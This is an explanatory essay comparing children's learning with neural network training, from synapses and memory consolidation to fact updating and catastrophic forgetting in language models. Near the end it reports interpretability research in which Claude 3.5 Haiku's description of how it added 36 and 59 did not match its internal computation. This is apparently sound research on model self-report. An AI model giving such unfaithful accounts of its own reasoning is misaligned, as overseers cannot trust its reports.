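Nobody can read or change the connections in a living child's brain the way an engineer can with a neural network's weights. Researchers rely instead on scans, electrodes, memory tests, studies of patients with brain damage and experiments on animals. They have a plausible account of how a brain stores a new word, but they have never found the connections that store one.

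### Connections that change with use

Neurons meet at synapses, where activity in one neuron makes the next more or less likely to become active. Neuroscientists think that learning changes the strength of these connections, much as training changes a network's weights. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb suggested that a connection grows stronger when the two neurons it joins are active together.

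Suppose a child hears "cat" while she looks at one. Neurons that respond to the sound and neurons that respond to the sight are active at the same time, so the connections between them get stronger. Later, the word alone can bring back some of the activity that the animal caused. Learning this way needs no right answer or error signal, but it would also link "cat" to the sofa the cat was lying on.

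Brains can change a connection in many other ways. In MIT's *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals*, the neuroscientist Mark Harnett says researchers do not understand how the brain organises these changes so that learning is efficient.

### Why a brain might need two memory systems

The standard account of lasting memory is complementary learning systems theory. James McClelland, one of the modellers behind the Jets and Sharks network, proposed it with two colleagues in 1995. *A complementary systems account of word learning* (Davis and Gaskell, 2009) applied it to how adults learn words.

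According to the theory, the hippocampus, a structure deep in each side of the brain, records a new experience quickly, even after a single occurrence. For a new word, the record would include its sound, the object and the occasion. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, starts learning at the same time but changes only slightly. Later, during rest and sleep, the hippocampus reactivates its record, which trains the cortex further. The memory gradually depends less on the hippocampus, where the original record fades. Davis and Gaskell estimate that this process takes several years in humans and several weeks in rats, though it may be faster when new information fits what the learner already knows.

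A toy network with three connections shows why one fast system would cause problems. "Cat" uses the first and second connections, and "cow" uses the second and third. The network's answer is the sum of the weights on the connections a word uses, and it should be 1 for "cat" and −1 for "cow".

| Training so far | Weights | Answer for "cat" | Answer for "cow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cat" only | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
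| Then "cow", in one large step | 0.5, −0.25, −0.75 | 0.25 | −1 |
| "Cat" and "cow" in turn, many times | 1, 0, −1 | 1 | −1 |

To learn "cow" in one step, the network has to lower its answer from 0.5 to −1, so each of the two weights for "cow" falls by 0.75. "Cat" also uses one of these weights, so its answer drops from 1 to 0.25. But if the training keeps returning to "cat", the weights settle at values that give the right answer for both words.

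The network could also avoid the damage by giving "cow" two connections of its own. But then nothing it had learned about cats would help it with cows, because a learner generalises through the connections that different things share. In the theory, the hippocampus therefore learns quickly and keeps separate records, while the cortex learns slowly and uses shared connections. Replay then mixes the new word with older ones, like the alternating training in the table. Raviv and colleagues borrowed this idea when they replayed speech from earlier days to the First 1,000 Days models.

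Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated the problem in 1989 with networks that learned pairs of words. After training on new pairs with the same first words, the networks retained almost none of the old pairs. People who do the same task forget some of the old pairs but remember many.

### Evidence from rats and patients

As a rat moves around, certain cells in its hippocampus fire at particular places. Davis and Gaskell describe recordings in which the same cells fired again during deep sleep, in the same order. People with damage to the hippocampus have great difficulty forming new memories. They also tend to lose recent memories more than old ones, as we would expect if old memories no longer depend on the hippocampus.

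The cortex also seems able to learn a little without help from the hippocampus. Two patients who had lost almost all of their hippocampus could sometimes tell a face that had become famous since their injury from an unknown one, but they did much worse than healthy people.

Evidence from children makes the role of the hippocampus in word learning less clear. Some children lose part of the hippocampus from a lack of oxygen in their first year. Behm, Turk-Browne and Kibbe report in *The ubiquity of episodic-like memory during infancy* that these children grow up with poor memory for events but relatively normal general knowledge. Doctors typically diagnose the condition only in later childhood, when the children start complaining about their memory. If every new word had to pass through the hippocampus, we would expect the damage to harm their general knowledge much more. Perhaps the remaining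 tissue is enough, or perhaps the cortex can learn a word by itself if the child hears it often.

### New words after a week and after a nap

An adult who learns the invented word "daffodat" can recognise it straight away. Familiar words that sound alike interfere with each other's recognition, but "daffodat" starts to interfere with "daffodil" only after some time, usually including a night's sleep. Researchers take this interference as a sign that the new word has joined the person's vocabulary. Several studies have found the same delay in school-age children.

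In *Neural correlates of word learning in children*, Takashima, Bakker-Marshall and colleagues (2019) looked for the corresponding changes in the brain. They taught 30 Japanese words to 48 Dutch children, half aged eight to ten and half 14 to 16. The words named things the children didn't know, such as "tanuki", a badger-like animal in Japanese fables. The children met each word 16 times in one session. The researchers scanned the children's brains that day and again a week later, while the children judged whether the words they heard were real.

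After a week, the children still chose the right picture out of four for 79% of the words, down from 87% on the first day. Activity in the right hippocampus had fallen, as the theory predicts. But the drop was statistically significant only when the researchers pooled the Japanese words with familiar Dutch ones. Some of the drop may therefore have had nothing to do with the new words. For example, the children may have been more used to the scanner the second time.

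The researchers found no sign that the cortex had taken over. In earlier studies of adults, part of the left temporal cortex became more active for new words after a delay, but this didn't happen in the children. The new words hadn't joined their vocabulary either. If they had, hearing "geta", which means a high wooden sandal, should have helped a child recognise "slipper" as a real word more quickly, but it didn't on either day.

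Takashima and colleagues suggest that one session may be too little, or that foreign words for unfamiliar things take longer to integrate. The younger children also found it hard to lie still, and the researchers discarded five of their scans. The missing changes are therefore only weak evidence against the theory, and the study found at most the first half of the process.

Friedrich, Mölle and colleagues (2020), in *Sleep-dependent memory consolidation in infants protects new episodic memories*, tested the effect of a nap on 60 infants aged 14 to 17 months. The infants saw pictures of particular objects, such as a certain ball, and heard the word for each one. Half then napped, for about an hour on average, and half stayed awake. Afterwards, both groups heard the same words with old and new pictures, some matching the word and some not, while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity.

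With new pictures, both groups showed the usual brain response to a word that doesn't fit, so the infants who had stayed awake weren't too tired to process the words. But only the infants who had napped responded distinctively to the exact pairs they had seen before. This response was stronger in infants with stronger sleep spindles, which are short bursts of brain waves that researchers associate with replay.

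The infants who had napped also no longer showed the usual response when an old picture came with the wrong word. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that the brain was keeping the new memory apart from general knowledge for a while, which would fit the idea of separate records. The nap evidently helped infants remember particular events. But they already knew the words, so the experiment doesn't show how sleep affects learning new words.

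### What infants remember

Adults can't recall events from their first few years, a gap researchers call infantile amnesia, but infants do remember things for a while. In experiments that Wojcik reviews, infants learned that kicking moved a mobile attached to one foot by a ribbon. Two-month-olds recognised the mobile a day later, three-month-olds a week later and six-month-olds two weeks later. In a similar task with a toy train, 18-month-olds remembered for 13 weeks.

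For *Hippocampal encoding of memories in human infants* (2025), Tristan Yates and colleagues scanned infants' brains while they looked at pictures of faces, objects and places. The researchers later showed the infants one of these pictures beside a new one and measured how long they looked at the old one. From about the age of one, greater activity in the hippocampus when an infant first saw a picture was linked to signs of remembering it later. According to ScienceAlert's *Brain scans confirm babies form memories challenging long held beliefs*, this was true of 11 of the 13 infants over a year old, but not of the younger ones.

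Yates and colleagues conclude that infants can record individual experiences, and that infantile amnesia probably comes from losing access to the memories later. But the test used pictures, and remembering a picture is easier than remembering which word goes with it. The timing is also puzzling if the hippocampus is essential for learning words, because Elika Bergelson and Daniel Swingley reported in 2012 that infants know the meanings of many common nouns at six to nine months. The cortex may learn these first words slowly, through repetition, or the hippocampus may help at that age in ways the scans did not detect.

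### Categories before words

To learn that "cat" applies to all cats, a child's brain has to treat different cats as alike in some way. In *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex* (2026), O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues found that the brain does this long before the child knows the word. They scanned 130 awake two-month-olds looking at pictures and got usable data from 101. They used three pictures from each of 12 categories, including cats, trees and shopping carts.

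The researchers made a table of how similar the activity for each of 36 pictures was to the activity for every other picture. Researchers can make the same kind of table for an adult or a network, which lets them compare learners whose neurons or units don't correspond one to one.

In the ventral visual cortex, on the underside of the brain, pictures from the same category produced more similar activity than pictures from different categories. This was still true after the researchers allowed for the objects' size, colour, elongation and compactness. The correlation between the infants' table and the adults' was 0.58 at two months and 0.65 at nine months, when the researchers had usable scans from 44 infants.

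The infants' table also resembled that of a network trained to recognise objects, more closely than it resembled an untrained network's. A network trained on unlabelled pictures gave similar results, so a learner can acquire such categories without being told what anything is. O'Doherty and colleagues leave open whether two months of blurry vision were enough for the infants to learn them, or whether the brain can already distinguish categories at birth.

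These results come from combining many infants' scans. The researchers found no sign that an infant's patterns at two months were especially similar to her own at nine months.

The patterns also differ from what people know about the objects. In all age groups, including adults, the activity for rubber ducks resembled that for animals, although the adults presumably knew that rubber ducks aren't alive. In The Transmitter's *Infant visual system categorizes common objects by 2 months of age*, O'Doherty similarly says that the infants can distinguish a cat, "but do they know what that is, what it means?"

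### Children's brains and language models

For older children, some recordings come from inside the brain. *Emergence of Language in the Developing Brain* (Evanson, Bulteau and colleagues, 2025) used recordings from 46 epilepsy patients aged two to 46, who had a total of 7,427 electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. The patients listened to an audiobook of *Le Petit Prince* for 40 minutes on average.

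Brain activity carried information about speech sounds at every age. In children aged two to five, it also carried some information about words, such as how common they are and whether they are nouns or verbs. But this information was weaker than in older people, and it was missing from some of the areas where older people had it.

The researchers then compared the recordings with the activity of Llama 3.1 as it processed the same story, first with random weights and then with trained ones. In every age group, the trained model's activity predicted brain activity better than the untrained model's did. The researchers also tried to reconstruct the model's activity from the recordings, and found the patterns it gains from training only in the recordings of people aged six or over. If the youngest group did not really differ from the two older ones, differences this large would arise by chance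 about 2% and 4% of the time.

Evanson and colleagues see this as a sign that language develops in similar ways in the brain and in the model. But they compared the model only before and after training, so they can't tell whether it went through the same stages as a child. A three-year-old may also understand less of *Le Petit Prince* than a teenager, or pay less attention to it, which would weaken the match. The patients all had severe epilepsy, which can affect how language develops in the brain. Even the model with random weights predicted some activity in areas that process speech, so a model can match brain activity without having learned any language.

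Better language skills don't always make a child's brain activity easier to predict from a language model. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Language Representations Link Narrative Processing to Language and Literacy in Children*, scanned 23 Cantonese-speaking children aged 7 to 13 during a four-minute story, then used a small Google model to predict the brain activity of 16 of them. Even in the best-predicted quarter of each brain region, the correlation between predicted and actual activity averaged 0.17, and it was lower in children with better literacy scores. But the researchers predicted each child's activity by fitting to the other children's scans, so the better readers may have responded less like the rest of the group, which included several children with learning disorders.

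### From activity to storage

Electrodes and scanners can pick up the activity that the word "cat" causes in a child's brain. When that activity ends, the word presumably remains stored in the strengths of a great many synapses, which these instruments don't measure. The smallest unit in the infants' scans was a cube three millimetres across, which typically contains hundreds of thousands of neurons.

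The stored word may not be where the activity appears, because activity in one part of the cortex can depend on connections elsewhere. Similarly, Hochman and colleagues found that most facts in language models depend on several layers.

Neuroscientists call the lasting physical change that holds a particular memory an engram, and they have come closest to finding engrams in mice. They alter a mouse's genes so that neurons active during a chosen period start to make a light-sensitive protein, and they give the mouse a mild electric shock during that period. Later, in a different cage, they switch those neurons on with light from a thin fibre in the brain, and the mouse freezes as if it expected a shock.

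This method has even brought back memories that rodents formed in infancy and seemed to have lost. The psychologist Nicholas Turk-Browne, who worked on the study of infants' hippocampal activity, told Scientific American, "We can't do that in humans" (*We Make Memories as Babies*, 2025). Researchers would have to alter a child's genes and put fibres in her brain, which nobody could justify. They can't use mice instead, because mice don't learn words.

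The method would also work poorly for words. Researchers need to know when the learning happens, but a child hears "cat" hundreds of times. The marked neurons would include some that had responded to the kitchen or her mother's voice. Knowledge of a word is also harder to test than a mouse's memory of a shock, which researchers can detect by whether the mouse freezes. A child who knows "cat" can recognise the word, pronounce it, use it in a sentence and apply it to a cat she has never seen.

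Even in a mouse, switching on the marked neurons shows only that they can trigger the memory. They may start a process that draws on many other connections.

### How does a brain assign credit?

A brain that learns by changing synapses has to change the right ones. This is called the credit assignment problem, and backpropagation solves it in artificial neural networks. Researchers have disputed whether brains do anything similar since at least 1989, when the biologist Francis Crick argued that the cortex is not built for backpropagation.

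One objection is that synapses carry signals in only one direction, as *Somato-dendritic Synaptic Plasticity and Error-backpropagation in Active Dendrites* notes. An error therefore can't simply travel back along the connections that produced it. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a survey of alternatives to backpropagation, adds that the backward calculation can't begin until the forward one has finished, and that the network has to store all its activity in the meantime. A child in the middle of a conversation has no pause in which to run a separate backward calculation.

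A brain can also learn from a much simpler signal. When something goes better or worse than expected, chemicals such as dopamine reach large groups of neurons at once. If a child says "dog" and her mother frowns, the neurons that caused the mistake would get the same signal as those that didn't. This kind of learning works, but Harnett calls it inefficient. It has the same weakness as giving a language model one score for a long answer.

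Harnett's group looked for more precise signals in six mice (Francioni, Tang and colleagues, 2025, *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*). They connected eight to ten neurons in each mouse's brain to a display. Activity in half of these neurons turned a striped pattern towards a target angle, and activity in the other half turned it away. The mouse got a sugary reward when the pattern reached the target. The researchers therefore knew which neurons had to become more active relative to the others, which nobody knows for the neurons involved when a child learns a word.

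The researchers compared activity in the neurons' dendrites, the branches that receive input, with activity near the cell body. When the pattern was turning towards the target, dendritic activity was relatively strong in the neurons that helped and relatively weak in those that hindered. The reverse was true when the pattern was turning away. When the researchers activated other neurons that inhibit the dendrites, these opposite signals disappeared and the mice failed to learn.

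*Nature* published the study in February 2026, and Harnett describes it as the first biological evidence of teaching signals specific to individual neurons in the cortex. The finding is a good answer to the objection that brains can't be so precise. But learning methods other than backpropagation also use such signals. The signals in the study also differed from those in standard backpropagation because they followed whether the error was growing or shrinking, not how large it was.

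Francioni and colleagues don't know where the signals come from or how much of their function is to change synapses. The signals may partly help control the neurons from moment to moment, in which case blocking them could have disrupted the task as well as the learning. They were also faint. A program using them could tell successful attempts from unsuccessful ones 57% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

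Theorists have meanwhile worked out how a brain might carry out backpropagation despite the objections. In *'Backpropagation and the brain' realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026) designed a model of the cortex in which some neurons represent the input and others carry errors. The model makes the idea more plausible, but it doesn't replace recordings from real brains. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* concludes that no alternative yet matches backpropagation in scale and range of uses. That is mainly a problem for engineers, since evolution may have found a method they haven't.

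The dispute also affects the theory of two memory systems. The argument that a fast-learning cortex would overwrite old knowledge comes from networks that learn by gradient steps. Later versions of the theory use more biologically realistic learning rules, and Davis and Gaskell report that these versions keep the division between hippocampus and cortex. But if the cortex can protect existing knowledge itself, a separate system for new memories would be less necessary. People forget fewer old word pairs than networks do, which is compatible with either a separate system or protection within the cortex.

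## Does a correction erase the old answer?

After enough corrections, the child and the network both label the animal "cat". Either may have lost the old answer, "dog", or may have kept it while giving the new one. Asking for the animal's name again won't show which happened, because the answer would be "cat" either way. Researchers need a second test that could reveal the old answer if it remains.

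### A drug called Hoibalbali

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, built such a test for language models. They needed facts that no model had seen, so they used other language models to invent 150 of them, 25 each on politics, medicine, religion, science, society and societal bias. One was that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The training text stated each fact in ten ways, such as "A cure for Blue Striped Axzazari is Hoibalbali".

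The researchers trained a smaller model (three to four billion weights) and a larger one (11 to 14 billion) from each of four open families: Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2. During training, they tested whether each model could produce a fact, by asking "What is the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari disease?", and whether it could recognise one, by asking if a proposed answer was correct. The training text contained no such questions. Because models tend to agree with whatever someone suggests, the researchers also asked whether the same answer was incorrect. And they checked that the models rejected Hoibalbali as a cure for real diseases such as malaria.

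All the models learned to recognise the facts before they could produce them. For a while, a model could judge answers well above chance but produce almost none itself. More training usually closed this gap between recognition and production, though never completely in the smaller Phi-4 model. The training loss did not reveal the gap, since it could fall steadily while the gap opened and closed.

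To recognise a fact, a model has to choose once between "true" and "false", but to produce "Hoibalbali" it has to get several tokens right in a row. If the name has four tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.7, the probability of the whole name is 0.7⁴, or about 0.24.

Commercial models show a similar gap. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got half the answers right when asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013. When the researchers proposed scores instead, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones, for an average accuracy of 84%. A model that knew half the scores and guessed about the rest would average 75%, so GPT-5.4 apparently recognised some scores that it couldn't produce. It may also have known some of them roughly, which would be enough to reject a score that was ten points out.

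### Two cures at once

Davidson and colleagues then replaced the old answer with a new one in every training sentence and trained the models further. If the new sentences named a drug called Tolvenny, for example, the models learned to answer "Tolvenny" and practically stopped producing "Hoibalbali". But when the researchers asked whether Hoibalbali was the cure, the models still answered yes, and they also answered yes for Tolvenny.

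| Question | Before the update | After, if the old answer were gone | After, as the models behaved |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the cure? | Hoibalbali | Tolvenny | Tolvenny |
| Is Hoibalbali the cure? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Is Tolvenny the cure? | No | Yes | Yes |

The first question has the same answer in the last two columns, so it can't tell them apart.

Davidson and colleagues find this unsurprising, because nothing in the training said that the old fact was false. The way training changes probabilities helps explain why the update affected one kind of question so much more than the other. When the model completes "The cure is", the probabilities of all the possible names add up to 1, so if training raises "Tolvenny" to 0.95, at most 0.05 is left for "Hoibalbali". But "Is Hoibalbali the cure?" and "Is Tolvenny the cure?" are separate questions, and the model can give "yes" a probability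 of 0.95 for both. Training on the new sentences changes the answer to the Hoibalbali question only as a side effect, through weights that both tasks share.

A parent who says "no, that's a cat" rejects the old answer and supplies a new one, whereas the update only supplied a new one. To match the parent's correction more closely, researchers could add sentences such as "Hoibalbali does not cure Blue Striped Axzazari" to the training data and test whether the models stop confirming the old cure.

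The Hoibalbali example also has a weakness, since two drugs can cure the same disease. A model that accepts both is contradicting itself only if it has learned that there is just one cure. The researchers' test with the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs, avoids this problem because only one song can be at number three in a given week. GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 were worse at rejecting a wrong song when it had held that position a week before or after than when it was a random song from the top ten. The effect faded as the gap grew to five weeks. The models may have mixed up the dates, though. Both songs did reach number three, so neither answer is a corrected mistake.

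### Children understand more than they say

Children also understand words before they say them. Infants begin to understand common nouns some months before they say their first words, which typically appear between 10 and 15 months, according to I-LABS's *Vocabulary Growth*.

Parents' checklists (CDIs) show the gap between the words infants understand and the words they say. In *Moderating Effects of Early Pointing on Developmental Trajectories of Word Comprehension*, 77 infants understood about 51% of the listed words at 15 months and said about 6%. At 18 months they understood 61% and said 17%, and by 24 months they said 48%. The counts vary widely between samples and languages. *Early acquisition of complex syntax in Mandarin-speaking infants* reports that 12 infants aged 13 to 16 months understood 42 words on average and said nine. Infants in *Improving the robustness of infant lexical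 processing speed measures* understood about 280 words and said 57. Both groups understood roughly five words for every one they said.

Part of this gap has no counterpart in a model. A child has to coordinate her breath, tongue, lips and voice to say "spoon", so she may know which word she wants and still be unable to form it. A language model can output any token as easily as any other. A child may also understand "spoon" but have no reason to say it, whereas the researchers asked the models for every answer directly.

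Motor control probably doesn't explain the whole gap. In *A large receptive–expressive gap in bilingual children*, about 90% of 406 bilingual children did better at understanding than at speaking. Their speaking was also further below the test norms than their understanding. The children used to set those norms had to learn to control their mouths too, so a more likely reason is that bilingual children get less practice in each language. This is closer to what happened in the models, which needed more training to produce a fact than to recognise it.

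A better human comparison for the models may be an adult who can't think of a name but picks it out of a list at once. The adult can pronounce the name, so the difficulty must be in recalling it. Davidson and colleagues make this comparison and note that psychologists have long studied the difference between recall and recognition.

### The sun still goes round the Earth

Small children tend to think that the sun moves round the Earth, that plants aren't alive and that air is nothing. School corrects these beliefs. Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011), in *Ghosts of Theories Past*, tested whether the old beliefs disappear. They asked 65 college students to judge 200 statements as true or false, as quickly as they could without losing accuracy. The statements came in matched sets of four, like this one:

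| | True according to science | False according to science |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with early intuition | Rocks are composed of matter | Numbers are composed of matter |
| Conflicts with early intuition | Air is composed of matter | Fire is composed of matter |

If school had erased the old belief, the students should have judged "air" as quickly as "rocks". On average, they took 3.3 seconds over statements that agreed with intuition and 3.8 seconds over those that conflicted with it. They also made more mistakes on the conflicting statements, but this is weaker evidence that old beliefs survive, since some students may never have learned the science. On evolution, for example, they got 47% of the conflicting statements right, about what guessing would give. But the delay also appeared when the researchers counted only correct answers, and it was statistically significant in nine of the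 ten subjects.

The full study, *Scientific knowledge suppresses but does not supplant earlier intuitions* (2012), tested 150 students. It found signs of conflict for 86% of its 50 concepts, according to Shtulman and Harrington's *Tensions Between Science and Intuition Across the Lifespan* (2016). Shtulman and Harrington repeated the task with 104 younger adults and 48 older ones, whose average age was 65. The delay was 0.36 seconds in the younger group and 0.69 in the older group. Older people were slower at everything, but their delay was also proportionally larger, at about 16% compared with 10%. Ten science professors still had a delay of 0.46 seconds, but many of the statements were outside their own fields, so this doesn't show that scientists hesitate over statements within their field.

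A delay can have other causes. People may take longer over "air is composed of matter" just because they have thought about it less often. Stronger evidence comes from cases where people give the childish answer again. Shtulman and Harrington describe studies in which adults under time pressure were more likely to deny that plants are alive. Patients with Alzheimer's disease, even with plenty of time, tended to judge the sun and wind alive but not flowers and trees. They did as well as healthy people on equally demanding questions about physical objects, so general confusion probably doesn't explain their answers.

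Similar conflict appears soon after children start to learn science. Young and Shtulman (2020), in *How Children’s Cognitive Reflection Shapes Their Science Understanding*, gave statements about life and matter to 142 children aged five to 12. Even when the children answered correctly, they took about a quarter of a second longer over statements that conflicted with intuition. A seven-minute lesson that addressed misconceptions about one of the two subjects raised their accuracy on such statements from about 65% to 75%, but their speed improved no more in that subject than in the other.

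Shtulman and Young (2024), in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, found the same with 138 college students. Their accuracy on the conflicting statements rose from 81% to 92% after the lesson. The extra time they needed for these statements fell from 138 to 101 milliseconds, but it fell as much for the subject the lesson didn't cover, so practice with the task probably caused the drop. The lesson seems to have helped students choose the scientific answer without erasing the intuitive one.

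This resembles what happened to the models, with two important differences. People usually reject the old belief when asked, and only their hesitation suggests that it survives, whereas the models still answered that the old fact was true. People also keep encountering things that seem to support the old belief: they still see the sun appear to cross the sky and hear talk of sunsets and warm coats. An adult who hesitates may therefore be responding to what she sees every day as well as to a leftover childhood belief. After the update, the claim that Hoibalbali was the cure had no such support, because every sentence that said so was gone.

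Children may also benefit from noticing that a new fact conflicts with what they expected. In *Developing Conflict Monitoring Abilities Predict Children's Revision of an Intuitive Theory* (Holstein, Theobald and colleagues, 2025), 177 children aged five to nine predicted which of two objects would displace more water, then saw the result. Those who showed more signs of noticing conflict, such as wider pupils after an unexpected result, revised their beliefs faster. A gradient step also uses the gap between the model's prediction and the correct answer, but it doesn't make the model recheck its other answers.

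### Catastrophic forgetting

A network can also fail in the opposite way, when new training erases knowledge that nobody wanted to change. This is called catastrophic forgetting. It happened to the toy network when it learned "cow" in one large step and lost most of what it had learned about "cat".

Davidson and colleagues tested this too. They took models that had learned the invented facts and trained them on about 1,000 sentences with unrelated facts from Wikipedia. The models' ability to produce the invented facts collapsed. Their ability to recognise them declined more slowly and then levelled off, remaining higher in larger models and in those that had trained on the facts for longer. A researcher who tested only production would have concluded that the facts were gone.

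So training on new sentences can leave a model unable to produce a fact they don't contradict, and a model can still confirm a fact after training on sentences that contradict it. How much old knowledge survives depends on which weights the training changes, and a sentence doesn't change a weight more because it contradicts the model's answer to a different question.

Engineers can reduce the forgetting by mixing old material into the new. Davidson and colleagues cite evidence that when developers fine-tune a language model, even 1% of text from its pretraining can help. Another method, elastic weight consolidation, makes it costly to change weights that mattered for earlier tasks. In simplified form, the training lowers

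new loss + Σᵢ importanceᵢ × (weightᵢ − old weightᵢ)²

Training can freely change a weight with an importance of zero, but it changes an important weight only if doing so lowers the new loss by more than the penalty it adds. The penalty protects wrong answers as well as right ones, because nothing in the formula depends on which of the old answers were right.

### Looking for the old answer

A right answer after a correction doesn't show whether the old answer is gone or a stronger one is suppressing it. This is also true when engineers edit a fact directly in a model's weights, and when a child who has been saying "goed" returns to "went".

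Researchers can test whether a learner retains any trace of an old answer by measuring how quickly it relearns that answer. If a model relearns "Hoibalbali" in fewer training steps than it needs to learn a comparable new name, the later training can't have removed every trace. This test works even when the model neither produces nor recognises the old answer.

A parent could point to the cat and ask the child, "Is that a dog?" Small children often say yes to whatever an adult suggests, so the parent would also need to ask whether it's a cow. A child who says yes to "dog" and no to "cow" probably still has some of her old answer, even if she has called the animal a cat all week.

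## Can the learner say how it knows?

A parent could also ask the child how she knows that the animal is a cat. If learners could answer such questions reliably, researchers could easily find out what a brain or a network has stored. To check whether learners can, researchers need cases in which they already know the right answer.

### Two wugs

For *The Child's Learning of English Morphology* (1958), Jean Berko showed children a picture of a bird-like creature and told them it was a "wug". The next picture had two of them, and the child had to finish the sentence "There are two ...". Berko had invented the word, so a child who said "wugs" couldn't have memorised the plural. She tested 33 preschoolers aged four and five, some on only part of the test, and 61 first-graders aged five and a half to seven.

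Overall, 91% of the children said "wugs" (76% of the preschoolers and 97% of the first-graders). But only 36% could make "tasses" from "tass" and 28% "nizzes" from "niz", although 91% knew "glasses". Most of the others confidently said "one tass, two tass". Berko concluded that the children had a simpler rule than adults, in which a word ending in an *s*-like sound is already plural.

She worked this out from the children's answers. She wrote that it would be interesting to ask a child "how do you make the plural?", if there were some way to do so. She did ask why certain familiar things have the names they do, and only 13% of the answers explained a name by its parts, as an adult might. Two-thirds of the answers about Thanksgiving said the name came from eating lots of turkey. One child said that an airplane is "a plain thing that goes in the air". The answers show that a child can use a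 word correctly and still explain it wrongly, but because the questions were about the history of words, they don't show whether children can describe their own rules.

One boy also misreported what he had just said. He told Berko that a bell "ringed". When she suggested that he meant "rang", he replied that this was what he had said. When she asked again, he repeated "ringed". Berko thought he might not have heard the difference.

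### "I've always known that"

Taylor, Esbensen and Bennett (1994) tested whether children know when they learned something. In four experiments, they taught four- and five-year-olds new facts, for example that a tiger's stripes help to hide it, and then asked how long the children had known them. A majority of the children said they had known the facts for a long time, according to *Young Children's Reports of When Events Occurred* (Tang, Dickey and Samuelsen, 2016). The children also tended to think that other children would know the facts. The same happened with facts from chemistry demonstrations.

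After being taught new colour words, five-year-olds could tell what they had just learned from what they had always known, but four-year-olds could not. The four-year-olds did better when the experimenter made the teaching obvious. In one experiment, the children also received stickers, and 90% correctly said they had only just got them, so they seem to have understood the question.

The comparison with stickers was uneven, because a child can look at a sticker in her hand but not at a fact. Tang and colleagues made it fairer by having 55 children aged three to five learn facts and movements, colour pictures and pose for photos, in two sessions a week apart. The children dated the learning as accurately as the other activities. They did better when asked which of two things they had learned longer ago than when asked which they had learned before today, so some of the errors in earlier studies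 may come from trouble with words like "yesterday". This can't explain all the errors, because Taylor also reported that children had difficulty saying whether they had known "green" longer than "chartreuse", a word they had learned a minute earlier.

Small children can also be wrong about what they used to believe. Sobel (2007) describes experiments in which children found candles in a crayon box. Three-year-olds typically said they had known all along that it held candles, while five-year-olds said they had expected crayons. A three-year-old who has just learned to say "cat" may therefore sincerely deny that she ever thought the animal was a dog.

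Children get better at saying how they know something during the early school years. According to Tang and colleagues, by about age ten they do as well as adults on many tests of where their knowledge came from.

Children may be able to say whether they know something much earlier. In *Three-year-old Children Make Explicit Metacognitive Judgments*, Meyer, Proft and colleagues (2026) hid one of three toy animals in a box with a window. A partner who needed the answer to win a sticker then asked the child for help. Three-year-olds admitted they didn't know in 81% of trials when the window was blurry, and in only 2% when it was clear. In another of the studies, the experimenter who had hidden the animal asked the question, and three-year-olds admitted they didn't know in 45% of the blurry-window trials. Earlier research had found that children as old as six often claim to know in such situations.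 A child's self-report clearly depends on how someone asks for it, though the control studies gave mixed evidence on whether the partner's need for help made the difference.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

Researchers can compare a language model's account of how it reached an answer with what happened inside the model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got this, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens.

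To trace the calculation, the researchers trained a substitute for the model's feed-forward layers, built from 30 million features that are easier to interpret than the original units. They kept the model's attention patterns and added a correction for whatever the features failed to reproduce. They then calculated how much each active feature contributed to other features and to the answer "95", removed the minor contributions, and grouped features with similar meanings.

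This revealed two routes running at the same time. One was approximate, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other was exact but covered only the last digit, adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 to get a sum ending in 5. Of the numbers that end in 5, 95 is the closest to 92.

The map describes the substitute, so the researchers tested parts of it on the original model by suppressing or swapping features. In one test, the model was completing a citation and in effect had to add 36 to 1959. When they replaced the feature for adding 6 and 9 with one for adding 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as the map implied.

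The model's explanation was partly right, since it does seem to have memorised what 6 and 9 make. But when the researchers traced the answer in the conversation where the model described carrying, they found the same two routes. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process that shaped whatever calculation gave the right answers.

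The tracing method gives a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and it misses much even then. They can't rule out undetected carrying, but the model's own account is poor evidence for it. As *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out, a model produces its explanation in a further computation that starts from the finished answer, and this computation may not use whatever led to the answer.

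### Planting a concept

Taylor and colleagues could check children's reports because they had taught the facts themselves. Researchers can check a model's reports in a similar way by inserting a concept into its internal activity and asking whether it detects it. Lindsey did this with several Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026, first released in 2025).

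To get a pattern for "bread", for example, Lindsey recorded the model's activity after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activity for other words. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, added the pattern to its activity, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. Because the pattern itself makes the model more likely to mention bread, an answer counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before it named the concept.

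The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, succeeded in about 20% of trials when the patterns were added at the best layer and strength. To check whether the patterns just made the model say yes more often, Lindsey added them while it answered unrelated questions whose answer was no, and found that they didn't. But when he asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, just two of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept.

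Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two of the largest open models. Both models often reported detecting something but seldom named it correctly. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words, and 75% of the Qwen model's wrong guesses were "apple". If a model had partial access to the planted concept, we would expect its wrong guesses to be related to that concept, such as "law" for "justice".

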